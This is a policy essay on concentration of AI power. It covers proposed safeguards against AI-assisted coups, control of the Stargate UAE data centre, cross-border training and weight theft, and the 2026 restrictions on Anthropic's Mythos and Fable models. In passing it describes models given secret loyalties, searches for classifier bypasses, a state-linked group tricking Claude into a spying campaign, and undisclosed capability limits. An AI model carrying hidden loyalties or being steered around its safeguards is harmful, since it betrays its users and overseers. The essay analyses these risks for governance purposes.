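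A developer can defeat an audit by withholding data or code, and may claim it is protecting trade secrets. Davidson and colleagues also propose making tampering harder. Different teams would handle different stages of training, several people would review the code, and the company would store a digital fingerprint of the finished weights so that others could detect later changes. These measures have to bind the most senior executives, who are the most likely to demand an exemption. Two insiders working together might still get around some of them.

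Sharing access to AI would give a coup's opponents the means to respond. Davidson and colleagues propose making AI that is good at strategy widely available, and giving AI that is good at hacking first to people who defend important systems. Several public bodies would oversee military research capabilities, which would not be widely shared. Auditors and many employees would get the best AI for AI research, so that no small team could give an AI a loyalty too sophisticated for others to detect.

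Executives or officials could end these arrangements by citing security, and sometimes their concern would be valid. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that giving more people a dangerous capability raises the risk from terrorists and hostile states. Their four capability categories are military, cyber, AI research and general strategy, and none covers biology. A model good at both strategy and virology would be difficult to share under their scheme unless the developer could reliably block its biological capabilities.

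Another proposal is to share decisions between countries through agreements like the one Roosevelt and Churchill signed at Quebec. That agreement is a weak model for public control because neither legislature had a say and Britain never used its veto. A similar agreement on AI might stop one president from acting alone but still let a few leaders decide for everyone else.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that armed forces buy AI from several developers, so that no one company could turn most of the weapons against the state. The developers would also need to use different underlying models, because a hidden loyalty in a shared model could affect all their systems. The paper also recommends that no single officer command enough autonomous weapons for a coup, and that each weapon have a simple off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement. More tentatively, they suggest that autonomous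 weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens.

A defence ministry could undo much of this by choosing a single supplier during a crisis. That is a serious weakness, because most of the risk in nonplus's estimates comes from heads of government, who can pressure their own defence ministries. Davidson and colleagues still think imperfect safeguards are worthwhile, because many leaders might never plan a coup but would take an easy opportunity, and removing a safeguard would at least alert people who had reason to resist.

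These measures give foreign governments less protection. Such governments usually cannot change a developer's rules or compel it to hand over training data, and they may be the last to learn that a coup has begun. Davidson and colleagues propose sharing some capabilities and information with allied governments, but the developer's home government could stop that. A foreign buyer can better protect itself by using several suppliers from different countries and keeping the off-switches under its own officers' control. Few countries can choose among several suppliers of equally good AI, so using more than one may mean accepting worse systems.

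## AI data centres spread over several countries

A government that only buys AI from a foreign company has little power over it, but hosting the company's data centre gives the government more, because the machines stand on its soil and use its electricity. The biggest test of how much more is Stargate UAE, which is under construction near Abu Dhabi. It is the first foreign site of Stargate, the programme through which OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank build data centres for AI. In its May 2025 announcement, *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI aimed for ten partnerships with governments in a first phase and looked forward to a "globally distributed, democratically powered AI network", although the first partner, the UAE, is a federation of hereditary monarchies.

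### Who owns and runs Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is the first part of a larger campus. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) describes a plan for 5 gigawatts of data centres on about 26 square kilometres, including 1 gigawatt for Stargate UAE. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project, and its subsidiary Khazna is developing the site, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape*. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan controls G42. He is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

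OpenAI and Oracle will operate the Stargate UAE cluster in Abu Dhabi, with chips from Nvidia and networking and cybersecurity from Cisco, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI to operate new AI cluster in Abu Dhabi’s Stargate UAE project*.

OpenAI's announcement names the partners but not the owner of the land, the buildings or the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in a research institute's directory of large data centres, lists G42 as the likely owner and OpenAI as the user. It projects that the site will hold the equivalent of about 2 million Nvidia H100 chips in early 2028, at a capital cost of $37.9 billion.

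On 18 November 2026 Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction. The first 200 megawatts was due to start up in the third quarter of the year, according to UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch*. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described that phase as almost finished, but The National reported in late October that it was unclear how far the work had got. None of the partners appears to have announced that the cluster is running.

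OpenAI also did not say in its announcement whether it will store the weights of its best models in Abu Dhabi. To run a model there, it must load a copy of the weights into the chips' memory. The company could reduce the risk by running only older or smaller models there, or by keeping the weights encrypted and the keys in the United States. But OpenAI emphasises serving users across a region with up to half the world's population, and a site built for that purpose will need good models.

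Microsoft already has data centres in the UAE. In late 2025 it expected its spending on them to exceed $4.6 billion by the end of the year. Its American licences allowed it to install the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips under President Biden and another 60,400 under President Trump. An H100 does roughly three times the work of an A100, so the total is equivalent to about 27,000 H100s, less than a seventieth of the projection for Stargate UAE. Microsoft uses these chips to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. Some American companies' model weights are therefore probably in the country already, though Microsoft does not disclose where it stores them.

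### What the American export rules require

The United States decides who can receive advanced American chips in the UAE. Under the May 2025 deal, G42 would get a quota of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, keep 100,000 and leave the rest to American companies, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*. Nellis, reporting the launch for Reuters, wrote that the first phase would likely also have 100,000 chips.

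American officials had already experimented with approving data centre operators in advance, as CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes. A rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 went further. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), these recipients no longer need a licence for advanced AI chips:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces. State-owned companies and government contractors do not qualify.
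- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department gives notice of a change.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries, with no end date. OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft are on the list, and Anthropic is not.

Anyone else in the UAE still needs a licence. The exemption also applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list, and it does not override separate American restrictions on dangerous uses and users.

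To keep their status after April, G42 and Core42 must either become American companies or apply for a new approval. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, points out that the rule does not define what becoming an American company means. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026), thinks Abu Dhabi is more likely to hold on to its status than to restructure the companies. She expects the ambiguity to last as long as Washington sees commercial benefits and no evidence of risk.

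The deadline matters most if G42 owns the chips, because OpenAI and Oracle can import their own without a deadline. The rule covers shipments and transfers, so a lapse would hold up new chips for G42 but would not by itself switch off those already installed. The American government therefore has more leverage while chips are still being installed than after the site is full, at least until the chips need replacing.

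Saudi Arabia is in a weaker position than the UAE. The two started out equal, when the United States approved both the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. But Humain still depends on a licence that American officials can revoke for a particular product or user.

### Who can stop the machines

Each layer of Stargate UAE has a different holder, and most of them could stop at least part of the work.

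| Layer | Who holds it | What the holder could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | State-backed Emirati utilities | The whole site |
| Land and buildings | G42 and Khazna, under Emirati law | Access to the site and its cooling |
| Chips | Probably G42, with Nvidia as supplier | G42: the installed chips. The American government: new deliveries |
| Software and operation | OpenAI and Oracle | The work running on the cluster |
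| Weights | OpenAI | New models, and existing copies if it controls the keys |
| Law | The UAE over the site; the United States over its own companies and exports | Either government could order the companies to stop |

The Emirati state has unusually strong control over the electricity supply. At full load, 1 gigawatt of data centres would use 8.76 terawatt-hours a year, almost three times what all the country's data centres used in 2025. The National reports that state-backed companies are building a 1-gigawatt gas plant for data centres, as well as a solar and battery project that should supply another gigawatt around the clock from 2027. Companies in the UAE cannot yet buy power directly from a generator, so an American tenant could not easily find a supplier independent of the state.

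Far more people can stop the cluster than can run it. If the UAE cut the power, OpenAI could still serve the same model from Texas. If OpenAI withdrew its model, G42 might still have working chips but would need another model to run on them. The American government could act against either company. In June 2026, its licensing order led another developer to withdraw two models worldwide (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*).

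These vetoes protect the parties that hold them. If one party opposes a plan, such as an attempt by OpenAI's managers to use the site against the UAE, its veto may be enough to stop the plan at that site. A veto does much less against a model that is also running elsewhere, and nothing against a plan that all the parties have agreed on.

A government can also agree to give up its legal powers over a site. Since 2019 Estonia has kept copies of its core databases in a Luxembourg data centre that Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian permission. The UAE has been a leader in discussions about such "digital embassies", according to an adviser quoted by EnterpriseAM, though no Gulf state has one yet. The arrangement makes sense for a backup of a land registry, but a host that gave a frontier AI company the same immunity would lose its power to inspect the site.

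### When distant sites can train one model

Companies can easily run a model in many countries, because each user's request needs only one site. Training a single model across several sites is harder. In the usual method, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different text. After every step, the groups share the changes they have calculated and average them, so the copies stay the same.

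A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, at two bytes per parameter. A link that carries 1 terabit a second needs 16 seconds to send them all. If each site computes a step in 10 seconds and then waits for the exchange to finish, exchanging the full set after every step leaves the chips idle for 16 of every 26 seconds, or 62% of the time. If the sites exchange it only once every 500 steps, they wait 16 seconds for every 5,000 seconds of computing.

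| Speed of the link | Time for one exchange | Idle time, exchanging every step | Idle time, exchanging every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabit a second | 16 seconds | 62% | 0.3% |
| 100 gigabits a second | 160 seconds | 94% | 3% |
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 99% | 24% |

Distance adds little to these times. Abu Dhabi is about 13,000 kilometres from Texas, and light in a glass fibre covers that in roughly 65 milliseconds. The capacity of the link matters much more. At 16 terabits a second, about what one modern pair of fibres can carry, an exchange would take one second, which is fast enough for sites to do it after every step. Google trained its largest Gemini model of 2023 this way across several data centres on its own network. But the chips that share a single copy of a model exchange data many times within each step, so they need to be close together.

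When sites rarely exchange changes, their copies of the model drift apart. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that deals with this. Each site trains alone for several hundred steps and then sends out the total change in its weights. A second calculation combines the changes from all the sites, and each site continues from the result. In tests on small language models with eight groups of chips, DiLoCo matched ordinary training while sending about 500 times less data. A 2025 follow-up found that it still worked on models with up to about 10 billion parameters. Splitting the work among more groups usually reduced quality somewhat, but the reduction shrank as the models grew.

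In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model called INTELLECT-1 on chips spread across three continents. The model had 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens (pieces of text). The company reported that the chips were busy 83% to 96% of the time. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 6 × 10²² operations. Meta used about 600 times as many that year to train its largest Llama model.

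This is good evidence that training over long distances works for small models, but weaker evidence that it works for models with a trillion parameters, where even a slight loss of quality could waste a great deal of money. AI companies publish little about their biggest training runs, so they may have got further than the open research.

Training a model across borders increases the risk of theft, which calculations of idle time leave out. With methods like DiLoCo, every site holds a complete working copy of the model, usually before any safety training. A company that trained one model in five countries would give five host governments, and any thieves there, a chance to take it. A company worried about theft would therefore have good reason to train at home and use its foreign sites mainly for running finished models.

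### How concentrated AI computing power is

Published figures for each country's share of computing power depend on whether people count machines by location, owner or user. Woodward and Rogoyski write that two countries, in practice the United States and China, control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, citing an April 2026 index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. "Control" here could include machines in other countries that American companies use.

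A count by location gives a similar total. In May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in known AI clusters and China had 15%, according to a dataset from the institute that tracks Stargate UAE. The dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity, and secret or unannounced clusters were presumably the hardest to find. Stead and Hobbs's 2026 figure of over two-thirds for the top three companies shows that control is also concentrated within the leading countries.

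Stargate UAE would count as Emirati by location, probably Emirati by chip ownership, and American by use. A table of national shares could therefore show the UAE gaining independence while its ministries came to rely on an American model. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could connect every government agency in the UAE to the most advanced models. Davidson and colleagues worry about secretly loyal AI in foreign ministries, and their concern would apply in the UAE even though the computers were on Emirati soil.

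Data centre capacity in the Middle East is growing quickly from a low base. EnterpriseAM cites figures of roughly 1 gigawatt for data centres of all kinds, with 2.2 gigawatts under construction and another 12 planned.

### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

In March 2026, during the war that had begun the month before, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had struck the Bahrain centre because it helped supply intelligence to the American military. In September, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had stored in only one of its Emirati zones.

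In April an Iranian military video named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack. In October a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards warned that AI facilities across the region could become targets if fighting resumed.

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) treats such strikes as one way for states to compete over AI. Its model maps how a rival could put pressure on a country's supply of chips, electricity, water and skilled workers. Clancy and Naugle have not yet turned this diagram of causes and effects into a simulation, so readers can use it to find weak spots but not to rank them.

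Six people told Reuters that UAE officials were revising the project, and four of them expected a network of sites around the country instead of a single campus. Officials were also considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. The first phase would go ahead with some changes. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned.

Splitting up the campus would make it harder to destroy in one attack. The technical drawbacks could be small if the sites had fast fibre links, since they would be at most a few hundred kilometres apart. But each site would need its own grid connection, backup power and cooling. The Emirati armed forces would also have a larger part in protecting the sites, which would strengthen the UAE's position against its American partners.

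### What a host government would gain by seizing a site

There seems to be no documented case of a host government seizing a frontier AI data centre. If the UAE took over Stargate UAE in 2028, it would get some of the world's best chips, and it already controls their power supply. Under Davidson and colleagues' method, the equivalent of 2 million H100s could run between 16,000 and 160 million copies of a human-level AI, with 1.6 million in the middle of the range. Running them would require the weights of such a model, which nobody had in 2026.

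The model weights might be a more valuable target than the data centre itself. Openly seizing the site would warn other countries, much as seizing a plant would have under the 1946 atomic plan. Copying the weights would not, and the owner might not find out for months. Jesse Marks, the adviser who discussed digital embassies with EnterpriseAM, notes that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it. Encryption in the chips makes this harder, though researchers with physical access to a machine have broken some protections of this kind.

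If the UAE openly seized the cluster, it would lose its supply of American chips and probably the engineers who keep the cluster working. An American president could also freeze its investments in the United States, which the Federal Register values at over $1 trillion, and the UAE relies on American forces for part of its defence. These deterrents would be weaker in a country with fewer ties to the United States, or after a coup that brought in rulers who cared less about the money. Quiet copying carries less risk of retaliation, so it is the more plausible threat from a friendly host.

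### Whose power grows

Much of the evidence suggests that foreign sites extend American power. American companies will operate Stargate UAE, using American chips. In return for access to the technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute says the Gulf is positioning itself as "an integral part of America's global compute footprint".

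Soliman also thinks the Gulf is moving towards independence, helped by cheap energy, open models and careful investment. He describes a lock-in between the Gulf and the big American cloud companies that would make a complete reversal hard. G42 has talked to Google, Microsoft and others about joining the campus. If they do, one landlord will have several of the leading American AI companies as tenants.

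One site would still give the UAE only modest leverage over OpenAI. The computing power projected for Stargate UAE is one-fiftieth of what Davidson and colleagues assumed the largest AI company would have by 2030. Losing the site would harm a company of that size, but the company could survive. The threat would be more serious if several host countries acted together or if the company were short of chips.

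Abu Dhabi may gain more influence from its money than from its ability to cut power to the data centres it hosts. Its AI fund MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In November 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported new OpenAI agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, sovereign investors and energy companies. Funds in the region were also reportedly discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A company that needs such investors may give them favourable terms even if the host makes no threats.

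For now, the American government has the strongest position, since it can restrict the chips, the companies and the models, while Abu Dhabi can restrict only what is in the UAE. These powers are a check on OpenAI only as long as American officials use them in the public interest. An Abu Dhabi investment company bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for $500 million. Democrats in Congress have asked whether the purchase influenced the chip approvals. The purchase gives the president's family a financial tie to the country his officials are supposed to be checking, but it does not prove that the approvals were influenced.

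Very few people make these decisions in either country. In Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Tahnoun has both the company and the security post. In Washington, under the July rule, the Secretary of Commerce decides whether to add another company to the approved list, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. According to the Federal Register, the rule was exempt from the usual requirements for advance notice and public comment.

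## Restricted access to the Mythos and Fable models in 2026

American officials can also control who uses an AI model without restricting chips. In June 2026, an order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two of the most capable models in the world for all its customers. Until then, Anthropic had chosen who could use the most dangerous version.

### How Anthropic chose the first users

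On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in a system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Someone who finds such a flaw can repair it or use it to break in.

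Anthropic therefore started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations that maintain important software so that they could fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. The eleven launch partners, all American, included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. By June the first members had found over 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and were finding them faster than anyone could check and repair them.

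On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in fields such as electricity, water and health care. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Samsung and NATO were among the new members.

Anthropic discussed the restrictions with American officials but decided for itself who got access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying the company for access. Those it turned away seem to have had nowhere to appeal. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be better suited to such work, but it was still running the programme itself in October.

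### Two versions of one model

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. The public could buy Claude Fable 5, which used separate AI programs called classifiers to detect dangerous requests. When a classifier detected a question about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older, weaker model answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without the classifiers for hacking, and only Glasswing members could use it.

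This arrangement let Anthropic sell most of the model's abilities to everyone, as long as the classifiers worked. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a "universal" bypass, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities at once, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thought no developer could yet rule out such bypasses.

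Fable 5 also had limits that Anthropic had not disclosed. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company withdrew them within a day or so, after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". The hidden limits show that a developer can change what its customers' AI will do without telling them, though they are far milder than the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues worry about.

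### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign person, anywhere in the world, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners working legally in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company got 90 minutes' notice, according to *License to model* (2026), an article by the law firm HSF Kramer.

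Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An online account usually shows who pays the bill, but a billing address does not reveal the user's nationality. The National Law Review points out that many people also reach the models through other companies' software. For example, a bank's internal tool might pass on questions from staff in a dozen countries, none of whom has an account with Anthropic.

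Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone. Businesses that used them through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the order applied to Anthropic as the supplier. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to press reports cited by lawyers, an American company had warned senior officials that a bypass gave access to the model's full hacking abilities.

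Anthropic disagreed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), calling the finding narrow and saying that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new frontier releases. After two weeks of tests, it added that weaker models, including some from its competitors, could do what the Amazon report described. It still trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests.

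Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which was losing sales, but it has some support. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic says that researchers from the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed that the old and new safeguards were extremely strong. On the public evidence, this weakness probably did not justify withdrawing a model from so many people. Officials may have known more than they disclosed, and the British institute's progress towards a broader bypass gave them some reason for caution.

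### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence for something. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, according to Just Security, but it had never been known to use one against a particular AI model.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep goods from the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern, but it knows of no precedent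 for applying that regulation to all foreigners.

It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as an export. Under American rules, a "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who types a question and gets an answer never sees the model's weights or code, so the company has released neither. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of software was generally not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

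The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay argues that this reply is weak, because the deemed-export rules exempt compiled software even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

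Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic and finds it plausible that the department has this authority. He has suggested that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to make a controlled item. But the June letter restricted the models as a whole and named no such items.

One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether the order was legal. The order's legal weaknesses did little to protect anyone, because Anthropic had to obey within hours and a lawsuit takes weeks at best.

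### The quarrel with the Department of War

Anthropic was already in court against another part of the same government, the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department. The department wanted to use the company's models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic objected that this would include fully automated killing and mass surveillance of Americans. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic became the first American company that the department labelled a "supply chain risk" to national security, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

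A national security directive of 5 June then required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Even so, Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency use Mythos against foreign adversaries.

The digital rights group EFF thinks the administration has repeatedly singled out Anthropic. The timing and abruptness of the June order support that view, since it came ten days after President Trump chose a voluntary system for reviewing new models. But officials also asked OpenAI, which had no similar dispute with them, to limit its next release. Retaliation may have been only part of the reason for the order.

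A developer that refuses to help an army watch the country's own citizens is a check on the government. This dispute shows that the government can punish such a refusal by cancelling contracts, discouraging other customers and, since June, stopping sales.

### Washington chooses the users

On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, sent Anthropic a second letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that it allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5. The letter also allowed foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic to use the model. A German engineer at an approved American company could therefore use it, but the German government could not. The letter did not mention Fable 5.

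The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 began to return the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on protocols for future models. According to DW, Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also offered officials earlier access to new models, along with computing power to test them.

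| Date in 2026 | Who could use the version with the fewest limits on hacking | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | Anthropic |
| 2 June | About 200 organisations, once the new ones met security requirements | Anthropic, after talks with American officials |
| 12 June | No customers | The Commerce Department, though Anthropic chose a full shutdown as the way to comply |
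| 26 June | More than 100 American institutions | The Commerce Department |
| 1 July | The same institutions, with foreign partners to follow | Anthropic and the American government together |

Allied governments had no say at any of these points. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos, but the EU lost it a few days later. European officials' complaints about dependence were not new, but now they had an example. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight. At a G7 meeting, governments discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", which would still leave most countries out.

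Semafor reported that the US government was also concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Anthropic had checked its partners' security, but a company is in a poor position to judge another country's ties to foreign intelligence services.

OpenAI restricted access again in September without a public order. It classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking functions, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Two companies now decide which defenders can use some of the best tools for finding security flaws, and the American government can overrule both.

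### What the models can do in biology

The June order was about hacking, but Anthropic also restricts its models' use in biology. Earlier models refused a narrow range of questions about biological weapons. Fable 5 launched with a much broader restriction that sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. Anthropic worried that well-resourced groups might use Fable 5 for dangerous research, and that its models had become better at real scientific work.

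Anthropic says Mythos 5 helped its protein specialists do parts of drug design about ten times faster and produced strong candidates for nine of 14 targets. In another test, Anthropic's models predicted how genetic changes would affect a simple virus used in gene therapy, and beat AI systems built for work on proteins. These are the company's own results. They show useful scientific skill but do not measure whether someone could make a weapon with the models' help.

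Anthropic has two thresholds for that danger, CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. It published a system card with the two models, which is a technical report on their abilities and risks. There it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. Aum Shinrikyo, with its money and laboratories, would have been closer to that kind of attacker than the beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial were. Anthropic both sets the thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them, so outsiders have to trust its judgement on CB-2, the more serious threshold.

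The company planned to give a few life scientists a version of Fable 5 without the biology restrictions but with the hacking restrictions. Separating the two makes sense because a drug researcher doesn't need to break into computers.

Early access for defenders also helps less in biology. The maker of a web browser can send a fix for a newly found flaw to nearly every user within weeks. A new vaccine takes much longer to develop, and people then have to agree to take it. Restricting a biological capability to a few users for six months would therefore do less good than restricting a hacking capability for the same time.

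### How long the lead lasts

Restrictions on a company's own service stop working once someone else publishes a model that can do the same things. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and no government can switch off the copies. The UK's AI Security Institute has estimated that such models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. By that estimate, counting from 7 April, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would have arrived between early August and early November 2026.

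On 2 June, Anthropic gave a longer estimate, saying it expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027). OpenAI seems to have come close much sooner, since officials wanted to restrict GPT-5.6 less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

In July, the British institute and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had announced 100 days after Mythos Preview. This was the best public test of the gap. Woodward and Rogoyski give the main results.

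| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks out of 41 in which the model gained the most serious kind of control over a browser component | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated attack on a company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete simulated attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 was well behind, but one success in ten could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. The simulated network was weakly defended, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so ordinary customers would have got worse results from those models than the table shows.

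These results are consistent with the British estimate but cannot confirm it, because a model released after three months is weak evidence of what will exist after seven. Public release dates also understate the lead of a developer's own staff, who use a model before anyone outside does. A few months is useful for repairing software but would probably be too short to entrench a small group's power.

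### Should allies have guaranteed access?

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the June order showed Washington can take it away within days. They draw on the idea of a chokepoint, a place in an economic network where one state can cut others off. Losing access would harm attackers less than defenders, because attackers can use open-weight models or misuse ordinary commercial accounts. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state tricked Claude into doing most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations.

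Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries its GPS signal in a crisis, and that possibility alone led Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. A European Mythos would be harder to build. They think almost no country can afford to train a frontier model, because it costs billions of dollars and the cost rises each year. They recommend that allies negotiate guarantees of access and also run open-weight models on their own computers for sensitive work, which would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

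Countries that rely on Chinese open-weight models as a fallback could lose access to them. In July the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on these models, and it could press its allies to follow. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights. They also concede that most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as old software and default passwords, which a country can fix without a frontier model.

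In *The Anthropic episode*, Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, objects to calling the June order a weapon against Europe. He thinks it may have been a reasonable or badly judged response to a security problem, but not a deliberate "kill switch" for allies. Americans lost the models too, which supports his view. But the first institutions to get Mythos back, two weeks later, were all American, so allied governments could want a firmer arrangement even without suspecting malice.

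The strongest reason to restrict access is that every new user brings more staff and passwords that an attacker could exploit. This risk justifies checking users carefully, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, but it is a much weaker reason to sort them by nationality. The test in the June order would have excluded a hospital's security team in Oslo but not a criminal with an American passport.

Shared software strengthens the case for allied access. Hospitals and power companies around the world use the same operating systems, so a flaw that a Korean company finds and reports can protect people in Ohio. Chatham House adds that shutting out foreign safety institutes leaves everyone with less evidence about what the models can do. For cybersecurity, guaranteed access for vetted defenders in allied countries seems better than having Washington decide each case by letter. The case is weaker for biology,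 because few defenders need an unrestricted model and there is no quick fix to share.

A guarantee would have to bind the American government as well as the companies, but Lutnick's terms suggest that the government would not be bound. It would also protect only the countries that signed it, much as the Quebec Agreement gave Britain, but no other country, a say over the atomic bomb.

Anthropic has widened access since the summer, mostly on terms it set itself. In August it made Mythos 5 available through its security product, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). A later model, Fable 5.2, is on general sale. On 6 October Anthropic opened a three-tier programme and began moving Glasswing members into one of the tiers. Security teams can apply to the programme, and Anthropic decides who qualifies.

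## The argument over a single Western AGI project

Throughout 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI competed and separately decided who could use their most dangerous models. Some people think a single project developing all of the West's frontier AI would be safer. The American government could create such a project by merging the existing developers or by shutting down all but the leader. In *AI 2027* the President chooses a merger. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a less drastic programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, that would fund private companies to reach AGI first.

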